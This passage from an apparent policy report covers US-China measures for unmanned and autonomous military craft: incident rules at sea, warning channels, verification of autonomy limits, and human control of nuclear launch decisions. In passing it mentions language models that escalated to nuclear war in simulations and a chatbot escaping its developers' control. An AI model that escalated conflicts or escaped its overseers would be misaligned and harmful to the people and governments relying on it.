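5. **The capitals try to work out who ordered it.** Washington knows that the link failed but not what the vessel did afterwards. Beijing knows that its operator steered closer, if he has admitted it. A message that the incident was an accident, or that officers are still investigating, might persuade each government to wait.
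6. **Both navies want the wreck.** It contains weapons, software and the best evidence of what happened. If a Chinese crew tries to recover the American vessel while an American ship is on its way, people are now at risk. A rule against salvaging the other side's craft without consent could prevent this second confrontation.

The effect of a message depends on when it arrives and on whether an attacker would send the same one. Suppose that after the collision Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington ordered it, and Washington then says it was an accident. If an innocent government would say this 95% of the time and a guilty one 80% of the time, Beijing should lower its estimate only to about 17%.

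A notice that the American vessel had lost its link, sent before the collision, would be far more convincing. Suppose an innocent government manages to send one 70% of the time, while a government planning a collision sends one only 10% of the time because it would put the target on guard. Beijing's estimate of the probability that the collision was deliberate then falls to about 3%. If attackers learn to use the notice as an alibi and half of them send it, the estimate falls only to 15%. A visible lost-link procedure, in which the vessel slows down and turns away, makes the alibi less useful because it makes ramming harder.

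These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a missing notice looks suspicious once such notices are routine. With the original figures, Beijing's estimate would rise from 20% to 43% if no notice came. If officers use a channel only some of the time, an accident they don't report can look worse than it would have with no channel at all.

### The rules navies already have

The United States has agreed on written rules with both of its main rivals for encounters at sea. The table lists four agreements, and its last column mostly follows Shugart's reading of them.

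| Agreement | What it provides | Craft without crews |
|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Limits on dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, ways to communicate about naval movements, and regular consultation | Does not protect unmanned aircraft |
| US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Talks between officers about safety at sea and in the air, rather than detailed rules for manoeuvring | Officers could put them on the agenda |
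| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | Guidance for many navies on conduct and communication when ships or aircraft meet unexpectedly | Mentions unmanned aircraft but leaves out unmanned vessels |
| US-China memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014, with a 2015 supplement on aircraft | Rules of behaviour based on existing collision rules, and no boarding or salvage without consent | Appears to leave out unmanned warships and is ambiguous about unmanned aircraft |

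The 2014 memorandum's rules seem not to cover unmanned vessels because of how it defines a military vessel. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains that the definition relies on the 2014 code and Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under that article, a warship has a crew under military discipline.

Commanders who follow the memorandum avoid pointing lasers at the other side's sailors, but nothing in it discourages them from blinding an unmanned vessel's cameras or jamming its control link. The ban on salvage would not clearly protect the wreck in the scenario either. Other rules require things that an unmanned vessel cannot do. For example, ships must keep a constant lookout, as Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* points out.

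Civilian regulators are working on the same problem. As of early 2024, the International Maritime Organization planned to issue voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and to make rules mandatory in 2028. Navies could borrow from both, though neither will cover when an armed vessel may fire.

The 1972 agreement, which American and Soviet negotiators had worked on since 1967, has the best record. It reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions between the two navies without ending them. The agreement helped captains who wanted to avoid collisions, but it could not prevent deliberate ones. In the 1980s, Soviet warships still intentionally "shouldered" American ships, pushing against them to force them off course.

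China and the United States have done less well. In 2001, three years after they signed the consultative agreement, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew after they made an emergency landing on Hainan Island. Dangerous encounters continued after the 2014 memorandum. American and Chinese warships narrowly avoided a collision in 2018, and in 2023 US officials accused a Chinese warship of passing unsafely close to an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

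Shugart's explanation is more troubling than a gap in the definitions. He believes that Chinese officials treat military communication links as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, and that they deliberately raise the apparent risk of an accident to discourage American forces from operating near China. If he is right, rules that made encounters safer would reduce Beijing's leverage. Beijing still has a reason to want such rules, because Chinese doctrine stresses keeping "effective control" of a crisis, and an accidental war would mean losing that control.

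Agreements can do some good even when countries break them. India and China had promised to limit weapons along their disputed border, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they mostly fought with fists and clubs rather than guns. People still died, but CNAS suggests that more would have died without the agreements. Both sides have since broken them regularly, and some Indians now consider them almost meaningless.

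### A proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

When the US commission on AI recommended an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in 2021, Horowitz and Scharre had already sketched what one might contain. As precedents, they use the 1972 agreement and prize law, an older body of European rules about capturing ships in wartime. Captains at sea were often out of contact with their governments, so the rules set out in advance which ships they could attack, how to identify themselves and how to treat captured crews. A navy has to make similar decisions before an autonomous vessel leaves port.

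Rules about behaviour have an advantage over limits on software. A Chinese officer can't inspect an American vessel's code, but he can see whether it stops, turns or shows the right signal. Horowitz and Scharre suggest several things that an agreement might include:

- paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous a craft is;
- areas that autonomous systems must not enter, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner's flight path;
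- advance information about deployments in disputed areas;
- military consultations to settle questions, possibly with a hotline for use during an incident;
- a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous system fires only if someone fires at it first.

They give no minimum distances and no procedure for lost links, so a working group would need to settle both. The right distance depends partly on how fast vessels close on each other. Two vessels heading straight at each other, each at 30 knots, close at about 31 metres a second. A one-kilometre limit would give their operators roughly half a minute before a collision, while five kilometres would give them nearly three minutes. The group might choose the longer distance for armed vessels, or for any vessel that has lost contact.

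Shugart proposes a way to tell the other side that a craft has lost its link and "gone rogue", meaning it is no longer under effective control. The Diplomat's April 2024 blueprint also called for a procedure for such drones. Shugart would also add working radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors.

Assigning responsibility is harder. The simplest rule would hold each government responsible for whatever its vessels do, whether or not anyone ordered it, so that neither government could use a software fault as an excuse. But it might also discourage governments from admitting faults. Negotiators could reduce that problem by letting a government pay for damage without accepting that it had attacked anyone.

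Some of these rules would be difficult to keep. Before the First World War, prize law worked fairly well for surface ships, but a submarine that surfaced to follow it put itself in danger. Governments tried and failed to regulate submarines, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An unmanned vessel that shows lights and broadcasts its position gives up much of its ability to hide. A navy might accept this on a peacetime patrol, but it would almost certainly turn off the lights and broadcasts once it expected to fight.

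A navy can also lie when it labels a craft autonomous or remotely controlled. The 2024 CNAS report lists this difference among the things an outsider probably can't check, along with a craft's instructions for when to fire. Shugart therefore writes rules for all unmanned craft, whether or not a person is steering. This seems better, since a remotely controlled vessel can become autonomous as soon as someone jams its signal.

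Adversaries can also exploit predictable behaviour. Shugart notes that an adversary might provoke an unmanned craft to see how its operators or its programming respond. If American vessels always turn away at one kilometre, a Chinese captain can drive them out of an area by sailing towards them. The two navies could limit this by publishing only a few basic rules, such as how close a vessel may come, and not disclosing how their vessels respond to harassment.

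Permanent off-limits areas look unlikely in the South China Sea because incidents are most likely in disputed areas, and staying out of those could look like giving up a claim. Shugart suggests that during a crisis, either military could instead announce temporary areas where unmanned craft would operate unarmed.

American and Chinese officers could start without a new treaty. Under Shugart's plan, the United States would first declare, preferably with allies such as Japan and Australia, that its unmanned craft will also follow the existing rules. It would then use the existing maritime talks with China to make small changes to the 2014 and 2015 texts, leaving harder questions until later. Either side could suspend nearly all of the measures at any time. This makes them easier to accept, but it also means either side could suspend them at the start of the kind of crisis they were written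 for.

Both countries have shown some interest. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued in February 2020 for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as his example. American interest has lasted. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* repeats the proposal for an incidents agreement and suggests building on the current US-China maritime talks. According to Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, the time is right because armies can already use the technology but its future military forms are not yet fixed.

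### Testing the rules in a wargame

In 2023, CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, tested these ideas in a wargame. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave the project $100,000 and helped arrange another $100,000. The players included current and former American policymakers, senior officers, academics and staff from leading AI companies.

The game was set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both countries had deployed large numbers of unmanned craft. The organisers divided the players into groups and asked how the crisis would unfold depending on which confidence-building measures the two governments had adopted beforehand.

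According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart said the United States would give up little by doing so, because its military would probably program its craft to follow them anyway. Clear American behaviour would at least remove one source of confusion, which should prevent some accidents even if Chinese craft behaved recklessly. But it would do little in the scenario above, where the Chinese operator steers closer on purpose.

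But Shugart concluded from the game that the measures might be ineffective in a serious crisis, partly because both sides could want to use unmanned craft aggressively. Sinking a drone gives leaders a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a way to show resolve without killing anyone. If rules banned such attacks, leaders might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking a crewed ship.

A game like this is useful for exposing badly written rules, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. The published participant list includes no Chinese officials or officers, so the moves made for China probably reflect how outsiders expect it to behave. The subject was also so new that one participant believed people had spent more hours on it that day than in all previous work combined.

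### The warning channel of 2026

Rules can make accidents rarer, but some will still happen, and the governments will then have to tell each other what went wrong. Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the planned AI channel would carry rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Neither government has published a deadline for sending an alert.

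Which incidents trigger an alert will determine whether the channel is useful at sea. Before the September summit, Tom's Hardware reported that alerts might cover rogue AI anywhere in the world, as well as actions by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack. A collision between unmanned vessels would fit the second description. Bessent has since spoken of serious incidents involving a country's own "SI models", which sounds more like a chatbot escaping its developers' control than an equipment failure on an unmanned patrol boat.

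For weapons, an event should probably trigger a warning whatever its cause. An officer who loses contact with an armed vessel near Chinese ships knows it immediately, but engineers could take weeks to find out whether the AI was at fault. If the warning channel is only for AI incidents, the officer has to wait for the diagnosis or guess.

It also matters who answers a warning call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, as saying the real questions were how the text defines an incident and who sits at each end. Economic officials have led the talks so far. If a warning about a drifting vessel reached the US Treasury or a Chinese vice premier's office at night, someone there would have to find the right naval commander before the warning could help.

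The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. Their staff work around the clock and exchange short messages in fixed formats, mainly notifications required by arms control agreements. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees merit in copying this, partly because designing the forms would require officials to think through the technical and organisational questions behind them.

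Al-Sayed's main objection is that the centres work because governments report on their own weapons, while private companies run the most advanced AI. Some recent hacking by AI models became public only when the companies reported it, so a government might not know it had anything to warn about. This objection is strong against a general AI channel but much weaker against one for naval drones, because a navy owns its vessels, tracks them and usually knows when one stops responding. Autonomous weapons may therefore be one of the easier subjects for such a channel.

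The channel does not appear to be working yet. By early December neither government seems to have announced that it had opened.

### Jiang's hotline and the unanswered calls

Tianjiao Jiang, who called for a joint definition of human control, also wants a separate communication line between the US and Chinese militaries for AI incidents. He worries most about a cyber exchange in which one country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. According to The Straits Times, a government could use the line to say that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

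The third message, "We are investigating," may be the most useful. In the first minutes after a collision, neither navy is likely to know what happened, and an early assurance that proved false would make the next one harder to believe. Either side can truthfully say it is investigating almost immediately, and this gives the other side a reason to wait, though not indefinitely.

A military hotline would get messages to the ships more directly than a channel run by economic officials. But the two militaries already have a crisis line, and it failed in February 2023, when Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the US shootdown of a Chinese balloon that Washington said was spying. The same officials might not answer a new line either.

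Chinese officers are slow to respond, according to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, because junior officers have little freedom to act and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has chosen a response, which "may take days if not longer". The experts behind the hotline proposal think leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI incident was an attack. If both estimates are right, a conversation between senior officials will usually come too late.

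A working group could try to get around this by separating the first reply from the explanation. Officers on both sides would have standing permission to confirm receipt of a message and to send a fixed form giving the vessel's position, the time of last contact, whether it was armed and what it would do next. Neither step would require a political decision about who was to blame. The two sides could also use the line for routine notices and regular tests, so that a call would not seem alarming in itself.

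Beijing would have to give its officers this permission in advance, and it may not want to. If Shugart is right that China withholds communication to show displeasure, an automatic reply would weaken that signal. American negotiators could start by asking for little, perhaps only confirmation of receipt within ten minutes. If China refused even that, Washington would know not to rely on the line in a crisis.

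## What the parties could disclose and what they could verify

The United States and China could tell each other a good deal about how they approve and test autonomous weapons without revealing how any particular weapon works. Either country would find it much harder to check that the other is keeping a limit on autonomy, because a drone's autonomy comes from its software, which an inspector can't see from outside. Limits on things that inspectors can see, such as a drone's range, are easier to check but restrict autonomy only indirectly.

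### Practices that give away little

The US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy lists practices that governments could disclose. The United States launched it at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and updated it that November. The text appears with a commentary by Steene and Jenks (2023), under the same title. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the declaration.

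The Declaration has ten measures, none of them legally binding. It says governments should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of military AI lawful, have senior officials oversee its most consequential applications, and test it rigorously throughout its life. They should train users well enough that they don't simply defer to the machine, and provide safeguards such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should monitor it to make sure its critical safety features still work.

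The table shows how two governments might turn these measures into an exchange. The line between sharing and withholding is illustrative.

| Subject | What a government could share | What it would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | When a person must approve an attack | Plans for particular operations |
| Approval procedures | Which officials review a weapon, when, and which weapons are exempt | Files on individual weapons |
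| Legal reviews | The questions lawyers ask and the evidence they need | Their advice on a particular weapon |
| Test standards | The conditions a weapon must face and the results that would fail it | Its scores and known weaknesses |
| Accident reports | What happened, who had approved what, and what changed afterwards | Code and sensor recordings |

The United States would lose almost nothing by explaining its approval procedures, because Directive 3000.09 already describes them publicly. China's 2022 working paper let each country choose its own controls, so American officials could ask who approves a new Chinese weapon and whether that person has ever refused one.

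Each side would learn more from the other's test standards. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that an AI weapon's performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar surroundings. Engineers might train a weapon on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate parts of Europe, then find that it does badly in East Asia. A Chinese officer who learned that American drones must pass tests in tropical conditions could better judge how careful the Pentagon was. He would learn more from the scores, but they would also show him where the drones fail.

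Accident reports are probably the most valuable item and the hardest to obtain, since they record what a military would like to hide. The two sides could begin with reports of old accidents involving retired weapons.

The Declaration says that military AI should be auditable, but only by a country's own defence personnel. Steene and Jenks confirm that the drafters did not intend to give outsiders access. Governments that endorse the Declaration promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out its measures, but each government decides what is appropriate.

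### Who endorsed the Declaration, and what became of it

By mid-November 2023, 45 countries had joined the US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Sandia National Laboratories put the number at 55 in April 2025. China never endorsed the declaration. Analysts cited in Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* thought Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussion than in agreeing to limit its military options.

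The Declaration had its own working groups for a while. Delegates from 60 countries met near Washington in March 2024 and set up three, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024). The United States and Bahrain led the group on testing and safeguards, Canada and Portugal the one on training and documentation, and Austria the one on legal reviews and senior oversight. US officials valued the format because it let governments discuss military AI privately. The full group planned to meet again in 2025.

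The Declaration now looks dormant. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States was stepping back from leadership, and they described the Declaration's training and assistance for other countries as work "previously done". They wrote after a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, where neither the United States nor China endorsed the final document. The Spanish foreign ministry's list of endorsers has since grown to 45 but still includes neither country. The document wasn't binding, but Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

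China's delegate in A Coruña, Li Chijiang of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said relevant weapons must always remain under human control. He also said China would "maintain policy transparency", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Policy transparency could reasonably cover doctrine and approval procedures, though not test results. American negotiators could quote the phrase back to Beijing.

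The same newsletter summarises an article by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang on why China did not sign. Jin argued that the principles were vague, might lock in a Western lead, and could restrict a country that was still catching up. Jin also argued that military AI involves secrets that make any rule very hard to check, so each government worries that the other will break its promises. An exchange of procedures avoids most of this problem because neither side has to give up a weapon in return for what it learns.

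### Could the talks on model testing cover weapons?

Scott Bessent expects the SI Dialogue to bring an exchange on testing the advanced models that AI companies build, The Straits Times reported. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, thinks more sensitive subjects such as the weaponisation of AI could come up at later meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In 2025, Sandia researchers proposed that Washington open a separate official dialogue with Beijing on military AI.

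Some testing methods would carry over to weapons. Anyone who tests a chatbot or a drone has to record exactly which version they tested, try it in varied conditions and test it again after an update. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a study of programs that act on a user's behalf, notes that even a well-documented evaluation can't show that a system will behave the same way in a new setting. Weapons testers have the same problem because they can't fully reproduce wartime conditions.

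A company may want to know whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, but a military needs to know whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor while it is being jammed. That answer is secret, and the economic officials who run the SI Dialogue don't have it and probably couldn't share it if they did.

The two governments might do better to exchange methods than results. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines the risks of joint research, which might make dangerous systems more capable, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in shared tools. It finds that research on verification and shared protocols might suit cooperation between rivals particularly well.

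There is also a precedent for sharing a safety device. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States gained from safer Soviet weapons, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. It would similarly gain if Chinese drones stopped reliably on command. A stop command is riskier to share than a lock, because an enemy who can imitate the signal can disable the drone. The two sides could agree on how to test the function while keeping their signals secret.

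### Why software limits are hard to check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of their land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, but allowed the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the two missiles as identical from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted.

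This worked because the banned missile had a physical difference that nobody could remove remotely, and because inspectors could measure it without learning how to build the warhead. A limit on autonomy has neither advantage. Two drones with the same shape, weight, camera and computer could differ only in whether their software requires an operator to confirm each target. Even if an inspector identified them correctly, a software update could remove the confirmation step from thousands of drones the next day.

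An army may not need a software update to remove human approval. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* points out that a single loitering munition may switch between attacks that a person authorises and attacks that the AI carries out, depending on the mission. Officers could honestly show inspectors the approval step and then turn it off in wartime.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the same difficulty in data centres. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure uranium enrichment, but permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical trace that distinguishes them.

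Inspectors could instead ask to read the code. A Chinese engineer who read an American drone's targeting software might learn what it looks for and how to fool it, so the Pentagon would almost certainly refuse. Even if inspectors could read the code, they might still disagree about what it does. Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, say that techniques for working out what happens inside a neural network can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

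The approval step is probably ordinary code and easier to read than the network that recognises targets. But the inspector would also have to confirm that the rest of the fleet runs the same code. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can show whether two copies match. The check works only if the drone's computer reports the correct fingerprint and nobody replaces the software after the inspector leaves.

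### Counting platforms

The parties could use satellites and visiting officers to count large platforms such as unmanned warships, "mother ship" drones and trucks that launch swarms. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty is a precedent, with checks similar to those in nuclear agreements, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

Small drones are much easier to hide than tanks. An army could store thousands in a warehouse, launch them from shipping containers, or buy more from a civilian manufacturer. An honest count would also show the other side where the launchers are, which would help it plan to destroy them. And because the count can't distinguish autonomous drones from remotely controlled ones, the two sides would have to accept a cap that covers both types.

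Inspectors could also visit factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspections of military production sites for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years, but expects a lack of political will and the loss of secrecy to be large barriers.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every drone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes random sampling for AI chips, and the same arithmetic applies to drones. If inspectors examine each drone with probability p, and n drones are illegal, the chance that they examine at least one illegal drone is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% sample and 100 illegal drones, that chance is about 63%.

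That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise an illegal drone on sight, which is reasonable if the drone is too large but not if it has forbidden software. If inspectors recognise only one in ten of the illegal drones they examine, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 10%, just below the lowest detection threshold in the earlier arms-race illustration.

### Limits on range, payload and location

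An observer can estimate a drone's range from its size, its engine and its fuel or battery, and can check the estimate by watching it fly. An army could cheat by fitting a larger battery, reducing the warhead's weight or carrying the drone closer to its target by ship. Inspection would probably reveal little about performance that intelligence agencies hadn't already estimated.

A range limit would seldom affect both sides equally. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. If the two governments banned autonomous drones that can fly more than 100 kilometres, China couldn't send autonomous drones from the mainland to Taiwan's main island, but Taiwan's defenders could still use shorter-range American ones against an approaching fleet. Beijing would probably refuse unless it got something in return, perhaps a limit on American drones based elsewhere in the region.

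Inspectors can check a payload limit by weighing warheads and measuring the space for them. However, troops could fit heavier warheads later, and a limit that still allowed small warheads would do little about swarms, which are dangerous because of their numbers.

The two governments could also keep armed autonomous systems out of certain areas. Satellites and radar would show whether a large unmanned ship had entered one, but they could easily miss a truck full of small drones. Either side could move its weapons back into an area within hours, though the movement might warn the other side.

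The Open Skies Treaty shows how rivals can observe each other while limiting what they see. Bucknall and colleagues explain that its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, and that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off. American and Chinese officials could choose a resolution that shows launch trucks but not the equipment on them.

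### Witnessed tests

Foreign officers could attend a trial in which a drone has to request approval before attacking, stop when told to, and turn away after losing its link. They would see what the drone does without needing to know how its software works.

The host could cheat by bringing a specially prepared drone or by programming its drones to behave well at the test site. Choosing a drone at random from a unit's stock would make it harder to substitute a prepared one. Letting visitors choose the time and the scenario from an agreed list would help guard against special programming. The host could still change the software after the test, and a drone that passed in a desert might fail in a forest.

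Witnesses to a drone test would learn something about the drone's speed, sensors and reactions to jamming. The two sides could limit this by keeping visitors away from the equipment and reporting only whether the drone passed. They might first practise on an old drone that neither intends to use. The United States and the Soviet Union did something comparable with nuclear weapons when they worked together on ways to check each other in the Joint Verification Experiment.

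### Logs of human approval

A military could record every approval in a log that reveals later changes. Each time an operator approves an attack, the computer calculates a hash from the new record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the function that combines them. If someone alters an old record, every later hash changes. An outsider who holds a recent hash can then see that the log no longer matches it, but cannot tell what the original record contained.

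*Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, uses this method but lets the log hold a hash of a sensitive item instead of the item itself. The item's owner can reveal it later and show that it matches the hash. The Pentagon might give Beijing one hash a day, which would reveal almost nothing by itself, and after a disputed attack disclose only the record of that attack.

A log like this can't show an attack that nobody recorded. Zhao illustrates what else an auditor would need with an invented company that says a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The mail gateway's records show that one such email went out. The agent's own chat window contains a confirmation for it, but the records of the separate server that issues permissions contain no approval, so the company's claim is false, whatever the agent's log says. Without the server's records, the auditor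 could not have decided whether the claim was true.

Zhao's method depends on comparing records from different sources. In a military, the drone, the command computer and the ammunition store all belong to the same organisation, which could falsify all three sets of records. Some of the evidence would therefore have to come from outside, such as from the other side's radar or from wreckage. Officers could also fire unlogged drones, or approve hundreds of targets without looking at them. As Zhao notes, even complete records don't show what the person who approved an action understood.

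Many attack drones destroy themselves and any records on board, and jamming may prevent them from transmitting those records first. A log kept by the launching unit would survive, but it might show only that somebody approved the launch.

### Reviews after an incident

After a collision or a mistaken attack, investigators could compare the approval log with wreckage, radar tracks and statements from the operators. Because the investigation would cover only one event, the weapon's owner would have less to reveal than in a general inspection, though it might still have to expose a serious flaw.

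The owner could refuse to take part, delay until it had edited its records, or recover the wreck first. These tactics work less well when the victim has its own evidence. Ukrainian specialists learned about Russian targeting software from a captured module without Moscow's help, although they were lucky that it was unencrypted.

Even honest investigators may not find the cause of an AI failure. Fujimoto and Benz warn that such failures are often hard to explain simply, which makes it hard for a government to promise that one won't happen again. A review could begin by establishing when the operator last had contact with the weapon, what that person had approved and whether anyone sent a stop command.

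A right to investigate is also worth little if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows members to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* records that none had taken place. A working group could avoid this disuse by reviewing every accident above an agreed level of damage, so that asking for a review wouldn't be an accusation.

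### Whether to wait for better verification

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that arms control for military AI isn't ready and that AI researchers must help lead the work of preparing it. Rivals would have to agree on which model weights, code, training data and logs to share. They would also have to agree on a computer system that they all trusted to examine the material, and no such system exists.

Fujimoto and Benz's most discouraging comparison is with the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments and private companies both do biological research, laboratories worldwide can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. After decades of negotiation, the convention still has no formal verification system. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes the convention as "notoriously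 violated", which also shows the danger of relying on promises.

Some of their other evidence applies less well to drones. They cite experiments in which language models played national leaders and sometimes escalated to nuclear war, and argue that nobody can verify that an advanced model won't do this. This is a good reason to distrust an agreement about AI that advises presidents. But a drone that recognises fuel tanks makes a much narrower decision, and an agreement on its range would not require anyone to predict its reasoning.

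Recent technical work on verification has mostly focused on the large data centres where companies train and run advanced models, rather than on weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching secure processors to AI chips to enforce agreed rules, but says governments could probably exempt consumer chips. The scheme would therefore probably miss the cheap civilian computers found in Russian drones. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power used for military AI, hypothesising that this tracks risk more closely in military AI than in AI generally. That may be true of large command systems, but cheap drones are a counterexample.

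Supporters of unverified norms make a more modest case. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) presents the Political Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus rather than a detailed set of rules. Such a norm can last without inspectors if governments benefit from following it. An army has its own reasons to test a drone before using it near its troops and to want a way to stop it. It has much less reason to keep a human approval step when jamming would block the approval and make the drone useless.

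The two governments therefore don't have to wait for the research before exchanging procedures or test standards. The United States would lose little if China broke a promise to share its test standards, and it could stop sharing its own. But American forces might not discover that China had secretly broken a ban on autonomous targeting until a war. Fujimoto and Benz are right that the tools for checking such a ban don't exist, and neither government should give up an important weapon in the hope that someone will develop them. Partial checks suit agreements that carry a moderate risk, such as a cap on large unmanned ships, because a few hidden ships would not decide a battle.

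## Nuclear weapons and nuclear-related systems

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest commitment on military AI that the United States and China have both published, but it covers only one of four problems that people often run together as "AI and nuclear weapons":

- **Launch authority:** a machine might authorise a nuclear attack without a person's approval.
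- **Warnings and advice:** AI might mislead the people who make that decision.
- **Autonomous delivery vehicles:** a drone or torpedo that steers itself might carry a nuclear warhead.
- **Conventional threats to nuclear forces:** autonomous systems without nuclear warheads might find or attack missile submarines, mobile launchers or NC3, the command, control and communications systems that detect an attack and carry leaders' orders.

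A working group on autonomous weapons could do most about delivery vehicles and conventional threats, since both involve drones that its members would already be discussing. It could do less about launch authority and warning systems, because nuclear commanders control these and are very secretive about them.

### Letting a machine authorise a launch

If software could authorise a launch, a false alarm might start a nuclear war before anyone questioned it. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may still want retaliation to be automatic, so that an enemy gains nothing by killing them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to ensure it could retaliate after such an attack. But a rival that doesn't trust such software has a new reason to look for ways to disable it, which could contribute to an arms race as well as a crisis.

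Nuclear-armed states do not appear to have given AI the power to decide to use nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a SIPRI report (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), quotes Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, as saying in December 2024 that replacing a human in this decision was "currently impractical". The word "currently" leaves open the possibility that Russia will change its position.

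### What Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This sentence appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI. The next sentence adds only that the two countries should consider the risks of military AI and develop it prudently and responsibly. The official Chinese summary echoed the point about nuclear weapons, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

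The commitment therefore applies to a single decision. It does not define human control or specify how much time or information the person must have. It also leaves out early warning, targeting, military advice, self-steering delivery vehicles and conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Neither government accepted inspections or scheduled further talks on the subject.

The United States had already promised more than this on its own. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover much of the warning system. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, having a human in the loop has historically meant that people check the information the systems provide, fix technical problems and make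 the launch decision. China has not publicly accepted a commitment that broad.

The United States took about two years to get the narrower sentence. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on it as the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, and his former colleague Chris McGuire describe the effort in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Defense Department officials thought the idea was strange, and he believes it got into the 2022 review partly because they had more important things to argue about. Britain and France made similar commitments later that year.

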